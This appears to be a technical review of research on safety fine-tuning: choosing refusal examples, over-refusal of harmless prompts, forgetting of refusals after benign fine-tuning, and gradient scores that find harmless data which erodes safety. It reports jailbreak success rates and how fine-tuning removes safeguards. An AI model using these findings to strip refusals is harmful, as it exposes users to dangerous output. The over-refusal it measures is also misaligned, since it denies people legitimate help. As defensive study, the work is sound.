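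A reward model scored answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average was 2.37 for a model trained without safety examples.

| How the examples were chosen | 100 examples | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Equal numbers per category | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Equal numbers per category, refusals only | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
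| Closest to category average, refusals only | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Similar to labelled examples, refusals only | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Taking equal numbers of refusals from each category works better than choosing refusals at random, but the advantage nearly disappears as the number of examples grows. Compared with random choice, it lowered the score by 0.25 at 100 examples, 0.29 at 150 and only 0.04 at 1,000. The difference in attack success rate (ASR) also shrank on SALAD-Bench, which includes prompts designed to get around safeguards. At 150 examples, the ASR was 27.4% with random choice and 20.4% with equal numbers from each category, and at 1,000 it was 7.1% and 6.3%.

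The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness with "only 0.05% additional training data". The reduction matches the drop from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples, but 100 is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. The baseline also has no safety data, and adding 100 random examples lowers its score by 22%. The method that scored 1.39 did worse with 150 examples than with 100, so luck probably contributed to that score.

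Careful selection doesn't save many examples either. Interpolating between the random results suggests that a developer would need about 205 random examples to match the score of 1.19 that 150 selected ones achieved. The extra refusals would cost little to produce. For another experiment, Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 3,000 responses as refusals for roughly $0.70. Selection would be more valuable if it made a model equally safe with less over-refusal, which rose noticeably on XSTest as the number of examples increased. The study does not compare over-refusal between methods at equal levels of harm.

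The paper is about preventing forgetting, but its main model seems to be the base version of Llama 2, which would have had little refusal to forget. Another test, on Llama 3 8B Instruct, is closer to replay, in which a developer mixes safety examples into later training to preserve refusal. With 100 examples, the harm score was 0.83 when they were chosen at random and 0.70 when each category had the same number of refusals. For Mistral, the scores were 0.72 and 0.70.

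### Ten examples, and what they fail to teach

Some models need far fewer examples to start refusing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, worked with s1.1-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned all its weights for five epochs on each of three safety datasets, using either the whole dataset or a sample of ten examples. "Safe responses" in this table is the average over three tests:

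| Training data | Examples | Safe responses | Harmful answers on BeaverTails | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 55.1% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 5.7% | 51.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 17.1% | 49.2% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 3.1% | 30.2% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 40.0% | 81.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 28.8% | 43.8% |

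Ten examples taught the model to refuse, but not to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After training on ten examples from STAR-1, it refused nearly 70% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The difference in over-refusal between ten examples and the full dataset was greatest for R1-ACT, whose reasoning traces first assess whether a request is harmful. The ten sampled requests were all harmful, so every assessment led to a refusal. The model trained on the full dataset was better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, but it also gave harmful answers to 40% of the BeaverTails prompts, so some of its lower over-refusal may simply reflect a weaker tendency to refuse.

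Ten examples would probably not have been enough for the 2023 LLaMA models. s1.1-7B is built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which responded safely 82.8% of the time on the same three tests. Xie and colleagues argue that safety training mostly activates knowledge a model already has. Here, the ten examples may have restored a behaviour that reasoning training had suppressed.

Larger safety datasets also damaged the model's reasoning. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of these examples rose from 100 to 600. The researchers suspected that the style of the responses was the cause, because s1.1-7B would not have written them that way itself. When they had the model rewrite the reasoning and answers in its own words before training, its accuracy was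 48.7% and it still responded safely 96.3% of the time.

### How refusal becomes attached to harmless words

Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pretend to be real customers. Creating a video, endorsing a product and asking for help are all harmless, but training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal. The researchers call these harmless parts "refusal triggers".

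A test of how far refusal spreads used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and then rewrite the result in three increasingly loose versions. The loosest version of the filing-cabinet prompt only asks how to obtain documents safely from an office environment. Before safety training, the uncensored Llama 3 8B refused 2.0% of the loosest versions. After training with the lower weight on refusals (α = 0.2), it refused 45.4% of them, compared with 71.4% of the closest versions. The model therefore refused less often as prompts became less similar to the harmful ones, but it still refused many that had little in common with them.

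*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains the spread in terms of gradients. For a prompt x, let z(x) be the scores the model gives to each possible first token of its response. The effect of training on x on the response to another prompt, x′, depends on

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ

K is large when the weight changes that affect the scores for x also affect the scores for x′. The researchers estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and 25 ordinary prompts. K between the harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high from the start and hardly changed during safety training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) therefore teaches the model to refuse without teaching it to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them.

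This study added 250 harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, each paired with a helpful answer. This did not improve Llama 3 8B's results on OR-Bench, where it still answered 59% of the harmless prompts. Using the same prompts in a separate stage before SFT, which pushed the model's activations for harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes apart, raised that share to 85%. The model's rate of safe responses fell from 93% to 91%, and its accuracy on two question-answering tests fell by five or six points.

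Xue and colleagues had more success with look-alikes in the training data, possibly because they derived the look-alikes from the harmful training prompts. With the closest versions, the model refused 21.1% of ordinary questions from the Koala dialogue dataset, compared with 54.6% and 60.3% with looser ones. But ASR on SORRY-Bench was higher with the closest versions, at 8.0%, compared with 3.5% and 4.2% with the looser ones.

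In the paper's results, even the closest versions left over-refusal above the baseline, although the paper's text says it fell below. On a difficult part of OR-Bench, the model refused 16.8% of harmless prompts before safety training and 59.2% afterwards. With Alpaca as the harmless data, it refused 99.9%.

### Should the response state a refusal or explain it?

The response also affects how widely refusal spreads. *Refuse without Refusal* compares training on the refusal statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request"), on the rationale for it, and on both. The researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues. The prompts stayed the same while the responses varied. These are the shares of prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered:

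| Safety responses used in training | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Statement, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the refusal statement from the training examples made the model much more willing to answer harmless prompts but slightly less safe on MaliciousInstruct. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, with its compliance on MaliciousInstruct rising from 0% to 6%. Resistance to jailbreaks did not weaken. Across four tests, Llama complied with 20% of harmful requests after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on both statements and rationales.

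Specific explanations worked better than general ones. Explaining that counterfeiting money is illegal was more useful than explaining that "this kind of behavior" is illegal, presumably because it connected the refusal to the harmful act instead of to the rest of the prompt.

Repeated wording causes part of the over-refusal, whatever the words mean. When the researchers began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 71% without the phrase. Replacing a uniform refusal statement with 15 different ones raised the share answered from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening seems to let the model learn a shortcut, which is to produce the same first words whenever a prompt contains a suspicious term.

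The researchers tested this idea by training five versions of the model, each with the refusal statement added only to training prompts that contained a particular word (drug, kill, money, steal or shoot). Each version answered fewer harmless questions containing its own word. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%, while versions trained on other words stayed at 88% or 90%. The "money" version answered 36% of harmless money questions, down from 60%, but the other four versions also fell to 42%, so most of the drop had little to do with the word itself.

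### The ratio of refusals to helpful answers

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) looked for the best ratio in five models that can handle Arabic. They measured refusals on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. When trained on refusals alone, ALLaM, Fanar and Llama refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and both Qwen models did so within 30.

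Adding helpful answers to the data restored some selectivity. For each model, the researchers chose the run with the fewest refusals of harmless prompts among those that refused at least 90% of harmful ones:

| Model | Harmless / harmful prompts refused before | Helpful answers : refusals in training | Harmless / harmful prompts refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 95:5 | 16.5% / 92.3% |
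| Fanar 9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 80:20 | 14.0% / 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 95:5 | 22.0% / 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 95:5 | 18.6% / 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 95:5 | 22.6% / 92.8% |

Zbib and colleagues conclude that the best ratio depends on the model. The evidence comes mostly from Fanar, which refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts with a 95:5 mixture, while the other four models all did best with that ratio. The researchers tried only three mixtures for Llama and the Qwen models, and did not fully equalize the amount of training. Still, the same ratio can have very different effects. At 95:5, for example, over-refusal fell slightly in ALLaM and more than doubled in Llama and both Qwen models.

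Training length also matters. On a 70:30 mixture, ALLaM refused 39.9% of harmless prompts at checkpoint 50 and 19.5% at checkpoint 200, while its refusal of harmful prompts stayed above 92%. A developer who compared ratios at a single early checkpoint could easily choose the wrong ratio.

It is still unclear whether the order of examples matters. Researchers arranged the training files in four ways, including refusals first and helpful answers first, and found no detectable difference. Random order gave the best result in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce. However, the training software reshuffled the examples by default, so the models may never have seen them in the intended order.

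Direct preference optimization (DPO) after SFT did not improve all the models either. Qwen2.5 7B refused both kinds of prompt less often, at 13.7% of harmless and 89.5% of harmful ones. Llama became more cautious, refusing 31.3% and 96.2% respectively.

The harmful training prompts were all in Modern Standard Arabic, and refusal transferred poorly to Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters. After SFT, Fanar refused 53.3% of harmful requests in a separate set of Arabizi prompts, Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.3%, and Qwen2.5 3B refused 34.8%. These figures are less certain because the judge was right only 77.5% of the time on Arabizi. Still, they suggest that a safety dataset needs to cover the ways people write as well as the subjects they ask about.

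### Selecting examples by the features they activate

Categories of harm are a coarse way to measure coverage. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to measure it instead. Its dataset, Less is Safer, has 2,400 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless requests that resemble them.

The method first identifies features related to safety. If feature j is active in a share p of the safety prompts and a share q of Alpaca prompts, its score is

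score(j) = log[p / (1 − p)] − log[q / (1 − q)]

A feature counts as safety-related if it scores above zero. For example, a feature active in 20% of safety prompts and 5% of Alpaca prompts scores about 1.56. The method then builds the harmful half one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt with the most new safety features per word. Dividing by length keeps long jailbreak prompts from dominating the selection.

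The other half started as harmless prompts selected in a similar way. Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote each prompt until a safety classifier flagged it but Gemini, prompted as a judge, still rated it harmless. Gemini then wrote a suitable answer to each one.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to follow instructions from Alpaca but had no safety training. This table averages the results over their safety and over-refusal tests:

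| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmful requests only, chosen by features | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless look-alikes only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

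The full dataset offers the best balance by the paper's combined score, but the look-alikes seem to account for most of its advantage. The harmful requests came from TRIDENT-Edge, a published safety dataset. Choosing 2,400 of them by features led to almost the same rate of unsafe answers as choosing at random, and to slightly more over-refusal. The paper does not include a natural control, which would combine randomly chosen harmful requests with the same look-alikes.

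Feature-based selection did help when there were fewer examples. With 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core, a related dataset, the model gave unsafe answers to 10.0% of SALAD-Bench's jailbreak prompts, compared with 19.7% after random selection and 17.8% after choosing examples from clusters of similar prompts. The researchers did not report over-refusal for this experiment. The result fits Pham and colleagues' finding that careful selection matters most for small datasets.

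### Selecting preference pairs by their geometry

DPO trains on pairs of responses, so the useful quantity is the difference between them. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, represent each pair as a direction in the model's activations:

z = h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)

Here h is the average activation over a response, y⁺ is the accepted response, and y⁻ is the rejected one. Training on either of two pairs with nearly the same direction should have nearly the same effect, even if their prompts look different.

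The method finds the main directions in the largest of five preference datasets, then adds directions that are particular to each of the others. It measures how strongly each pair lies along these directions, which gives the pair a strength q and a position that can be compared with other pairs. For a chosen set of pairs S, it builds a matrix with entries

Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ qⱼ Kᵢⱼ

where Kᵢⱼ is close to 1 for similar pairs and close to 0 for very different ones. The aim is to make the determinant of L as large as possible. For two pairs of strength 1, the determinant is 1 − K². It is 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9 and 0.99 if their similarity is 0.1, so the method avoids near-duplicates. It adds pairs one by one, with a small bonus for strength.

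Zhang and colleagues used a geometric method to choose 30,000 of 259,000 pairs (11.6%) and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them. Averaged over four tests, the model resisted 96.6% of attacks, compared with 74.6% before training, 81.1% with 30,000 random pairs and 97.7% with all the pairs. The closest competing method that didn't require a preliminary DPO run chose pairs with a reward model and reached 96.0%. With 10,000 pairs, the geometric method reached 95.6% and random selection 81.0%.

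Random choice did not catch up as the budget grew from 10,000 to 30,000, unlike in the SFT experiments. It did much better on a larger model. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and LoRA, 30,000 random pairs cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 51.0% to 7.0%, and the geometric method cut it to 3.5%, a difference of seven prompts out of 200. The gap was wider on AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak attack, which succeeded 6.5% of the time with random choice and 0.2% with the geometric method.

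Diversity accounted for much of the benefit. When the researchers selected pairs by strength alone, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 10.5% to 25.5%. The selection takes less than 24 minutes, compared with about six GPU-hours for Laser, a rival method.

However, the study's "utility" score combines tests of truthfulness and toxic language, and neither measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. A model can resist attacks by refusing too much, so these results are better evidence that 30,000 well-chosen pairs can teach a model to refuse than that they can teach it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

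## Are some safety examples forgotten sooner than others?

After safety training, a model may refuse nearly every harmful prompt in its training data. If later fine-tuning removes some of those refusals, it could do so at random or affect the same prompts each time. A developer could train the model further on a recognisable group of vulnerable prompts, but can do much less about random losses.

### Forgetting in image classifiers

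The idea of tracking individual examples comes from image recognition. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues tracked each training picture as a network learned and recorded a forgetting event whenever the network classified the picture correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 31.3% of the pictures had no forgetting events in any of five training runs. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are easier to classify, the share was 91.7%.

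The same pictures tended to be forgotten each time, with a correlation of 0.89 between runs that used different random seeds. As a control, the researchers shuffled the gradients so that the updates were random but of similar size. Pictures were then forgotten at most twice, and usually not at all.

The most forgotten pictures were often unusual or ambiguous. When the researchers gave 20% of the pictures random wrong labels, those became the most forgotten. Many datasets have a long tail of unusual examples from rare subgroups, each with only a few members. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a network may have to memorize these examples to do well on similar cases later.

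Toneva and colleagues mostly studied forgetting within a single training run, where the network sees every picture repeatedly. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, studied a setting closer to fine-tuning. They trained a network on half of a dataset, continued training on only the other half, and recorded when it forgot each example from the first half. It forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly.

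### Counting forgotten refusals

Chen and colleagues applied this approach to safety training. They aligned Llama 2 7B on 2,000 safety examples derived from *BeaverTails* (2023), a large collection of questions and answers that people labelled for harm. They then fine-tuned the model on other tasks and repeatedly tested it on the original safety prompts, using a moderation model from the BeaverTails project to judge its answers.

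Let HSᵢ(t) be 1 if the model's answer to prompt i is harmful at check t, and 0 if it is safe. HSᵢ(0) is the result before fine-tuning. The measure of forgetting is

ForgotNumᵢ = Σₜ 1[HSᵢ(t) > HSᵢ(0)]

where the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Any example with a ForgotNum above zero is fragile, and the rest are robust. Four invented examples, each with five checks, show how this works:

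| Example | Before fine-tuning | Checks 1 to 5 | ForgotNum | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Safe throughout | 0 | Robust |
| B | Safe | Harmful at check 2 only | 1 | Fragile |
| C | Safe | Harmful from check 2 onwards | 4 | Fragile |
| D | Harmful | Harmful throughout | 0 | Robust |

The two-way split treats B and C alike, although B might be a passing error while C is a lasting loss. It also counts D as robust, although the model never learned to refuse D and so had nothing to forget. If alignment left many examples like D, the robust group would contain some of the worst-learned examples in the dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the split is simple and suggest a continuous scale of vulnerability for future work.

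ForgotNum also differs from Toneva and colleagues' older count of forgetting events, which would be one for both B and C because each changed from right to wrong once. ForgotNum instead measures how long an example stays harmful.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

To find out whether different fine-tuning runs affect the same examples, Chen and colleagues compare three runs at a time. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets of forgotten examples and N is the number of safety examples, then

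CommonForgot = |A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃| / N

CommonForgotRatio = |A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃| / min(|A₁|, |A₂|, |A₃|)

Suppose that three runs forget 300, 600 and 600 of 2,000 examples, and that 210 examples appear in all three sets. CommonForgot is then 10.5% (210/2,000) and CommonForgotRatio is 70% (210/300). If each run had forgotten examples independently, the expected overlap would be 2,000 × 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 27 examples, a ratio of 9%. A ratio of 70% would therefore be strong evidence that the same group of examples is easily forgotten across runs.

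But if each run forgets 1,600 of the 2,000 examples, chance alone would produce a ratio of 64%, so a ratio of 70% would mean very little. A high ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the size of each set.

Chen and colleagues first varied the share of harmful examples mixed into SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With 10% or 20% harmful data, the model forgot about twice as many safety examples as with none. Many of the forgotten examples were the same in all three runs. The researchers then kept the harmful share at 10% and compared SST-2 with GSM8K, a dataset of maths problems, and AG News, a news-classification dataset. The forgotten examples again overlapped substantially, although the harmful examples differed between tasks.

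They do not compare the overlap with chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it if the fragile group is a minority, as they report, but without that baseline it is hard to judge how strong the pattern is. All the runs also seem to start from the same aligned model. If so, the overlap shows that different fine-tuning data expose the same weaknesses in that model, but not whether another alignment run on the same 2,000 examples would leave the same ones fragile. Toneva and colleagues addressed the equivalent question for images by comparing random seeds.

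Some indirect evidence suggests that the weaknesses carry over to other models. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B using the groups they had found with Llama 2, and it resisted later fine-tuning better than it did after ordinary alignment. But their training method also makes the model more resistant to weight changes in general, and they did not test it on Qwen without the groups.

### Are fragile examples rare, or badly learned?

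Chen and colleagues argue that fragile examples are under-represented in the alignment data, so the model doesn't learn them well enough. Their evidence is that the fragile group is smaller than the robust one. This is close to circular, since they define the groups by what the model forgets. A small fragile group shows that the model retained most examples, but the forgotten ones could still be about the most common subjects in the dataset. A better test would define groups in advance, for example by category of harm, and check whether the model forgets refusals more often in the smaller groups.

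The paper does not describe what the fragile examples are about. BeaverTails uses 14 categories of harm, so it should be possible to break the examples down by category.

Maini and colleagues' results count against rarity as the main cause. They built a version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset with subgroups ranging from 500 pictures down to 32. Subgroup size strongly predicted how late the network learned a picture, but hardly predicted how soon it forgot it. The test is fairly lenient, because the second half of the data also contained the rare subgroups and could refresh them. In their mathematical analysis of a linear model, the second half contains no rare groups, yet the model still forgets rare examples much later than mislabelled ones.

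This happens because old examples differ in how much they share with the new data. A horse mislabelled as an aeroplane looks like all the correctly labelled horses, so training on each of those pushes the network away from the wrong label it had memorized. A rare example shares little with anything in the new data, so its prediction mostly drifts with random noise. If refusal works in a similar way, the first refusals to be forgotten might be those for harmful requests that closely resemble the ordinary requests a model answers during fine-tuning. Adding more examples of rare harms might not prevent this, because the cause would be new data that contradicts the refusals.

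The claim that the model learned fragile examples insufficiently has somewhat better support. Chen and colleagues perturbed the aligned model's weights and plotted the loss for each group. The loss rose more steeply for fragile examples, so the model's refusals on them depended on a narrower range of weights. Some difference is expected, because the fragile examples are the ones the model forgot when fine-tuning changed its weights. Still, the plots suggest that the weakness exists before fine-tuning starts. Comparing the two groups' losses after alignment would show whether the model had learned the fragile examples less well, or equally well but less stably.

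### Could the judge create forgetting?

Even a small error rate in the judge can make many stable examples look fragile, because one harmful verdict is enough to classify an example as fragile. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers at random, and a researcher checks each example ten times, about 18% of stable examples will look fragile (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Real judges may well be less accurate than that. In *Representation Noising* (2024), a different classifier trained on BeaverTails reached an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 means no missed harms and no false alarms. The score does not give the false-alarm rate, but it suggests errors are common enough to matter.

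Random errors would not explain the overlap, because wrongly flagging 18% of examples in each run would alone give an expected CommonForgotRatio of about 3%. Errors that depend on the prompt are more worrying. Some answers are on the border between safe and harmful, and small changes in wording could change the judge's verdict in every run. Those prompts would look consistently fragile even if the model's behaviour had barely changed.

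Whether a fine-tuned model refuses a particular request can vary between repeated measurements. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on Dolly five times with different random seeds. After four epochs, the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. At least 40 requests must therefore have had different outcomes in the highest and lowest runs, and probably more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Part of this variation came from the training and part from sampling the answers. When the researchers tested a single model repeatedly, its scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

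Fine-tuning can also produce answers that a judge misclassifies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on ARC, which consists of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. The model's measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, but many of its replies to harmful requests were now single characters, which the Llama Guard classifier often marked as unsafe.

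SST-2 and AG News also use short labels as answers, so some of the forgetting that Chen and colleagues measured could have the same cause. GSM8K's answers are worked solutions in full sentences, so this cause is less likely for examples that the model forgot on all three tasks. Having people read a sample of the answers that changed from safe to harmful would resolve much of the uncertainty.

### Which categories of harm lose the most?

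For groups with a meaning, such as malware or fraud, a high rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning may only reflect a high rate beforehand. A simple correction is to divide the increase by the share of prompts that the model originally handled safely:

net loss = (harmful after − harmful before) / (100% − harmful before)

If harmful responses rise from 5% to 24% in one category and from 30% to 44% in another, both categories have a net loss of 20% of their initially safe responses. Prompts that change in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so detecting them requires prompt-by-prompt results.

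A model's safety before fine-tuning can also be a poor predictor of its safety afterward. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3 8B, both with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, on the same 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The ASR rose to 85.7% for one and 59.6% for the other.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) compared harm categories before and after benign fine-tuning in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA for 500 steps on either reasoning problems or medical dialogues, and averaged the results of three runs. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.2% to 12.4% after training on the reasoning data and to 38.9% after training on the medical data. It rose in all 11 categories, and most in malware, fraud and political campaigning.

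Before fine-tuning, the model had given harmful answers only in malware, political campaigning and privacy violation. These included two of the three categories that were worst after fine-tuning. The third, fraud, had no harmful answers before fine-tuning, so it is the clearest case of uneven forgetting in this study. Qwen2.5 7B also gave many harmful answers about fraud and political campaigning after fine-tuning, but it had started out less safe in more categories. Each category has only 30 prompts, so one answer changes its rate by 3.3 percentage points.

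Qi and colleagues had earlier found the same three categories, along with economic harm, to be among the weakest after benign fine-tuning. They used different models and a different judge, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one experiment.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, offer a possible explanation, although they did not fine-tune any models. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 categories, with one harmful and one harmless prompt in every pair. Subtracting the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones gave a direction v_c for category c. A mixed set of pairs gave a general harm direction v_g. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

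r_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

Here v̂_g is v_g scaled to length 1, and r_c is the category-specific remainder. To test whether r_c represents harm at all, they added it to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm.

For hate and adult content, the model often changed its answer to yes. For five categories, the effect was weak or close to zero. The ranking of categories was nearly the same in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. The five weak categories include all four that Qi and colleagues found vulnerable:

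| Category | Among the weakest in Qi and colleagues | Among the largest rises in Farn and colleagues (Llama 3 8B) | Category-specific harm signal in Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Fraud | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Political campaigning | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Economic harm | Yes | No | Weak |
| Tailored financial advice | No | No | Weak |
| Illegal activity, child abuse, physical harm, privacy violation | No | No | Some |
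| Hate and violence, adult content | No | No | Strong |

Refusals in the weak categories may depend almost entirely on the general harm signal. If fine-tuning weakened that signal, the model would have little other basis for treating a request for a fake invoice or a misleading campaign advert as harmful. Four categories chosen at random from 11 would all fall among a given five only 1.5% of the time, but a pattern found by comparing finished studies is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

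There are other explanations. Requests about fraud and campaigning often look like ordinary office work, so safety datasets may cover them less well, and judges may disagree more about the answers. A model can also recognise harm without refusing. In Qwen, the hate direction raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless instructions. A direct test of the idea would be to fine-tune these models and measure the general and specific signals before and after.

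### Language and phrasing

Models are safer in some languages than in others before any fine-tuning. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that Qwen, Gemma and Llama models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with less available text, while still answering harmless ones. The models' activations often still distinguish the two kinds of request in these languages. Adding a harm direction taken from better-resourced languages restores refusal, so the models seem to represent the harm but fail to turn it into a refusal. Safety training left this gap, so it isn't evidence about forgetting.

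Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, do measure the change. They translated 1,000 harmless training examples from English into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models with LoRA for one epoch on each version. Gemma 3 1B changed the most. This table gives the share of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests that it fulfilled when the test was in the same language as the fine-tuning data, with two calculations added:

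| Language | Before | After | After ÷ before | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.2% | 65.5% | 2.2 | 51% |
| Portuguese | 17.7% | 60.3% | 3.4 | 52% |
| Hindi | 16.6% | 42.0% | 2.5 | 30% |

Hawkins and colleagues compare languages by the ratio of the two rates, which makes Portuguese look much more fragile than English and Hindi slightly more fragile. Measured by net loss, Portuguese is level with English, and Hindi is well below both. So the conclusion that fine-tuning in other languages amplifies the damage depends partly on the measure, at least for this model.

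Rarer languages did not lose more safety in this study. In two of the six models, compliance rose relatively more in languages with more text online, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. The other four showed no significant relationship. The result in those two models is the opposite of what under-representation would predict, but a small model may also be too weak in a rare language to give a useful harmful answer. These correlations come from tests in the language of the fine-tuning data, so the training and test languages changed together. When the researchers tested every model in English instead, none of the six showed a significant correlation. The language of the fine-tuning data could still matter, since Gemma 3 1B fulfilled 76.8% of the English requests after training on Hindi, compared with 65.5% after training on English.

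*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) covers more combinations by fine-tuning in one language and testing in many. Harmful data in a single language substantially increased unsafe answers in all the languages tested, in both Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Safety training also carries over between languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included. Much of what a model learns about refusal is therefore shared across languages, and a developer can't assume that a refusal learned in one language will survive fine-tuning in another.

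The effect of a safety example's phrasing seems to depend more on how closely it matches the new data. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) finds that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on instructions in a particular style makes it more vulnerable to harmful requests in the same style. Whether a model still refuses a request could therefore depend on which customer's data it was fine-tuned on. Chen and colleagues identify fragile examples in advance by fine-tuning on Alpaca with 10% harmful data, which could miss refusals that only data in a different style would undo.

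## Which later training examples weaken refusal?

A company adapting a model often has more training data than it needs, so it could leave out the examples most likely to weaken refusal. A content filter can remove openly harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues' experiments with Alpaca showed that a model can also lose much of its safety when trained on ordinary instructions, where a filter would find almost nothing to remove. The company therefore needs another way to tell which harmless examples are risky.

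### Scoring harmless examples by their gradients

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for risky examples in Alpaca and Dolly, after using keywords to remove harmful prompts and refusals. They compared each remaining example with ten harmful requests, each of which had both a harmful answer and a safe one. If g(z) is the gradient of example z, scaled to length 1, and g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the harmful and safe answers, then

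score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

A high score predicts that training on z will make the model more likely to give harmful answers and less likely to refuse. The gradients cover only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually show whether a model is refusing.

To check the scores, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time, for five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 20. GPT-3.5 rated the answers to AdvBench's harmful prompts from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards the attack success rate (ASR). The original model's ASR was 0%. These are averages over five runs:

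| Examples used for fine-tuning | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 with the lowest scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |

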